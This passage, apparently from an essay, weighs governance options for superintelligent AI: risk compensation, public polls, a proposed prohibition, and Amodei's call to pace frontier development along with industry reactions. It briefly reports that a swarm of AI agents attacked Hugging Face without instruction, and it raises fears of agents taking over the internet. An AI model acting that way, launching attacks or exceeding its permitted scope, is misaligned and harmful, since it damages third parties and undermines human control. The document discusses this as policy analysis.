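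*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) argues that everyone who bears the risk should receive a share of the benefits as compensation. This would answer the complaint that a poor farmer faces the same danger as an investor in AI and gets nothing for it. Compensation makes a successful launch fairer, but it does nothing for the victims of a failed one, because only survivors can collect it.

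For now, the decision rests largely with a few company leaders, whose personal interests may favour more risk than everyone else's. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should, because they count only their own death as a loss if the launch fails and ignore future generations. The paper adds that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the danger. Suppose a company's leader would launch at any risk up to 20%. He waits while the risk is 30%, but if better techniques reduce it to 15%, he launches, and humanity faces a 15% risk that it would otherwise have avoided for the time being.

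### What the public says

Nobody can get consent from eight billion people, but pollsters have asked some of them about superhuman AI. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until they had proved it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, another campaign group, 60% favoured outlawing AI smarter than people.

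Both sponsors want restrictions, so their choice of questions deserves some suspicion. But polls of American adults by organisations without that aim have since found similar unease. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a September survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In that survey, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said it was developing at about the right speed, and 8% said "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

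Fewer people want to stop AI development than to slow it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents four options for American AI companies, and 47% wanted them to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who would wait for proof of safety with people who would never build superhuman AI, so it doesn't show majority support for a permanent ban.

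In the Associated Press survey covered by Pointer (2026) in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, 70% of people under thirty were worried about the speed of AI development, as were 60% of those aged sixty or over. Young people are more willing to wait, as Bostrom's reasoning suggests they should be, but most older people are also willing, even though they have the least time left.

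These questions don't quantify the danger or mention patients who would die during a delay. The answers show that people are uneasy, but not how much risk they would accept for a cure. Americans and Britons also make up only about a twentieth of the people whose lives are at stake.

### Prohibition or a slower pace

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute also published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports developing it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with political opponents such as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

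Public support is the closest a society can come to giving consent. The condition of scientific consensus is harder to meet, because scientists may never agree that a system is safe before someone builds it. The prohibition could then become permanent, an outcome that only the worst-case rule favours in the table of options. Supporters of the statement can answer that anyone who wants to risk everyone's life should carry the burden of proof.

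In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks for much less. He wants companies to keep training models but increase their capabilities more slowly. He gives two reasons for writing the September essay. First, AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. He fears that within six to twelve months a swarm with similar motives but greater abilities could take over the entire internet.

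He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the table overstates the risk of extinction after a two-year pause. Lowering that risk from 10% to 5%, and adding the five percentage points to the probability of the good outcome, raises the pause's expected value from 59 to 69. That is higher than the 65 for launching now, so even someone who gives bad outcomes no extra weight should pause.

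The essay proposes three steps. First, companies would admit independent evaluators, who would have offices, access badges and company laptops (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

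Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that AI development should be slower. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and said that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed independent auditors, but he wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster and didn't want a handful of organisations in control.

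Critics questioned Amodei's motives. Huang and Isaac, in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*, report that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, told the companies they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. This ignores Amodei's point that a company that stops alone doesn't stop its rivals. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, made a better criticism. He supports independent evaluation but opposes limits that the leading laboratories negotiate among themselves. He wrote that "preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective" (Asianet Newsable, *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs*, 2026). Amodei does say that one merit of coordinated pacing is that developers would not have to sacrifice commercial advantage.

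Others think companies will be careful without any agreement. In Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*, Nvidia's Jensen Huang says companies should run as fast as they can and stop if something seems out of control. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg points out that they face heavy liability if their models cause harm. Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent harms whose victims could sue, but it gives no extra protection against extinction, which would leave no one to sue. Huang's advice works only if a company notices the danger while it can still stop.

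The governments that matter most were unwilling to slow AI development. Trump called the fear that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and concludes that the slowdown won't happen. At the other extreme, some of Amodei's readers thought pacing was nowhere near enough and that development should stop entirely.

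Later, at the end of September, Trump and the leading American companies signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also pace the most advanced AI and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process that drives an intelligence explosion.

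Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also rejects the idea that building AI is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, since the size of the risk depends on how people build it. That is a fair criticism of any table that treats the odds as given, but it makes it more important who decides. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A law would take part of the decision away from those leaders, but an American law could not bind Chinese developers. Amodei's plan for China still depends on cooperation that has so far produced little more than a hotline for reporting incidents.
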